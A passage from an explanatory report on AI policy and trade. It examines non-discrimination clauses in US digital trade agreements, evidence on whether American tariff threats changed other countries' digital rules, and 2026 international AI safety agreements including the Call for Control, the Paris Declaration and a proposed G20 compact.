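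The reply is that governments regulate the companies that can do the most harm, and in technology many of those are American. Malaysia had this principle written into a footnote in its agreement, under which it "has the right to regulate in the public interest". Seven of the other eight agreements in the blog's comparison have nearly the same clause on digital services without the footnote, and Bangladesh's covers only digital products. The footnote begins "For greater certainty", which treaty drafters use to confirm what is already true, so an American lawyer would have only a weak argument that the other countries gave up something Malaysia kept.

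None of the agreements defines discrimination. The clause on digital taxes bans discrimination "in law or in fact", which also covers neutral rules with unequal effects. The clause on digital services omits those words. A government could argue that negotiators left them out deliberately and that only openly unequal rules break the clause. The United States could answer that "discriminate" ordinarily covers both kinds of rule.

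Suppose Malaysia required an independent safety evaluation of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and twelve models qualified, nine of them American and three Chinese. American companies would bear three-quarters of the burden. But if the risk of a serious cyberattack rises with a model's abilities, Malaysia would have a good reason for the threshold, and the Chinese developers would face the same test. The rule would be much harder to defend if Malaysia exempted a Chinese or Malaysian model that was equally capable of hacking.

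Revenue thresholds are harder to defend as safety measures, since a small company can build a dangerous model. But they aren't necessarily aimed at American companies. California's SB 53 also uses one, and nearly all the companies it affects are American.

Giardini tried to find out whether American pressure was changing other countries' rules. In February 2025 the White House had issued a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations. Giardini compared the eight months before it with the eight months after, using a database of digital policy changes:

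- The total number of entries fell by about 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328.
- New restrictions on data flows fell by roughly a quarter.
- Developments in direct digital taxes fell by more than half. Canada, for example, withdrew its 3 percent tax to keep its trade talks with the United States going.

The larger falls in taxes and data rules are consistent with governments avoiding the subjects that most annoyed American officials. Giardini didn't claim that the pressure caused them, and countries may also have had fewer new data laws left to write. The effect on AI rules was limited and appeared mainly in the technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, although Britain had reportedly delayed an AI law to stay aligned with the United States. In the year after the study, the EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models and Australia announced a regulator, so American pressure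 hasn't stopped governments from adopting binding AI rules.

### Cooperation without trade treaties

In the autumn of 2026, governments also made several agreements on AI safety that had no trade conditions. The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* came first, during the UN General Assembly in September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, together with the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they wanted mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to consider creating an international body to check compliance.

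Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan to develop standards that would help each country recognise good security practice. Their institutes will regularly exchange information on risks and testing methods, and sensitive reports can be shared through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement builds on a 2024 partnership and doesn't depend on a trade negotiation.

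On 9 November, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

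The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If the format includes test settings, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, readers in other countries could see which results are comparable.

So far it's only a promise. The declaration sets no deadline, doesn't describe the format and lets the signatories decide which findings are sensitive. Other governments most need the results on hacking and weapons, which a developer or institute is also most likely to withhold. Companies agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with their existing arrangements.

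The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration attracted different governments:

| Governments | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore, Spain, European Commission | Signed | Did not sign |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| China, India, United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

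Of the two texts, Britain, France and Japan signed only the one without mandatory testing or a new international body. Those omissions may explain their choice, but there are simpler explanations too, such as France's role as host. The United States signed neither text, but several of the most important American developers signed in Paris. For a foreign institute that wants access to models, a company's signature may be more useful than a government's, unless the government tells the company to wait.

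Avoiding trade treaties therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit. A dispute over food rules can't lead to the suspension of the Paris Declaration, because the declaration isn't attached to a trade deal. But a government that ignored the declaration would lose no trade benefits, and nobody could take that government to arbitration.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to bring in the countries that didn't sign. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, India and the United States, so an agreement there would reach the main governments missing from both autumn texts.

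The G20 normally works by consensus, so any of those governments could weaken the text. Independent checks may be the hardest part to agree on. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, as Butcher reports, but British ministers want tougher rules. Incident reporting looks easier, because Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

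British officials will have to negotiate the compact with the United States while the two countries are arguing about the digital services tax. They could offer a concession on the tax in return for American support, but the American government could later threaten to withdraw that support to get further concessions on the tax. If they keep the two negotiations separate, they'll have less to offer, and the compact will depend on whether American officials want it for its own sake.
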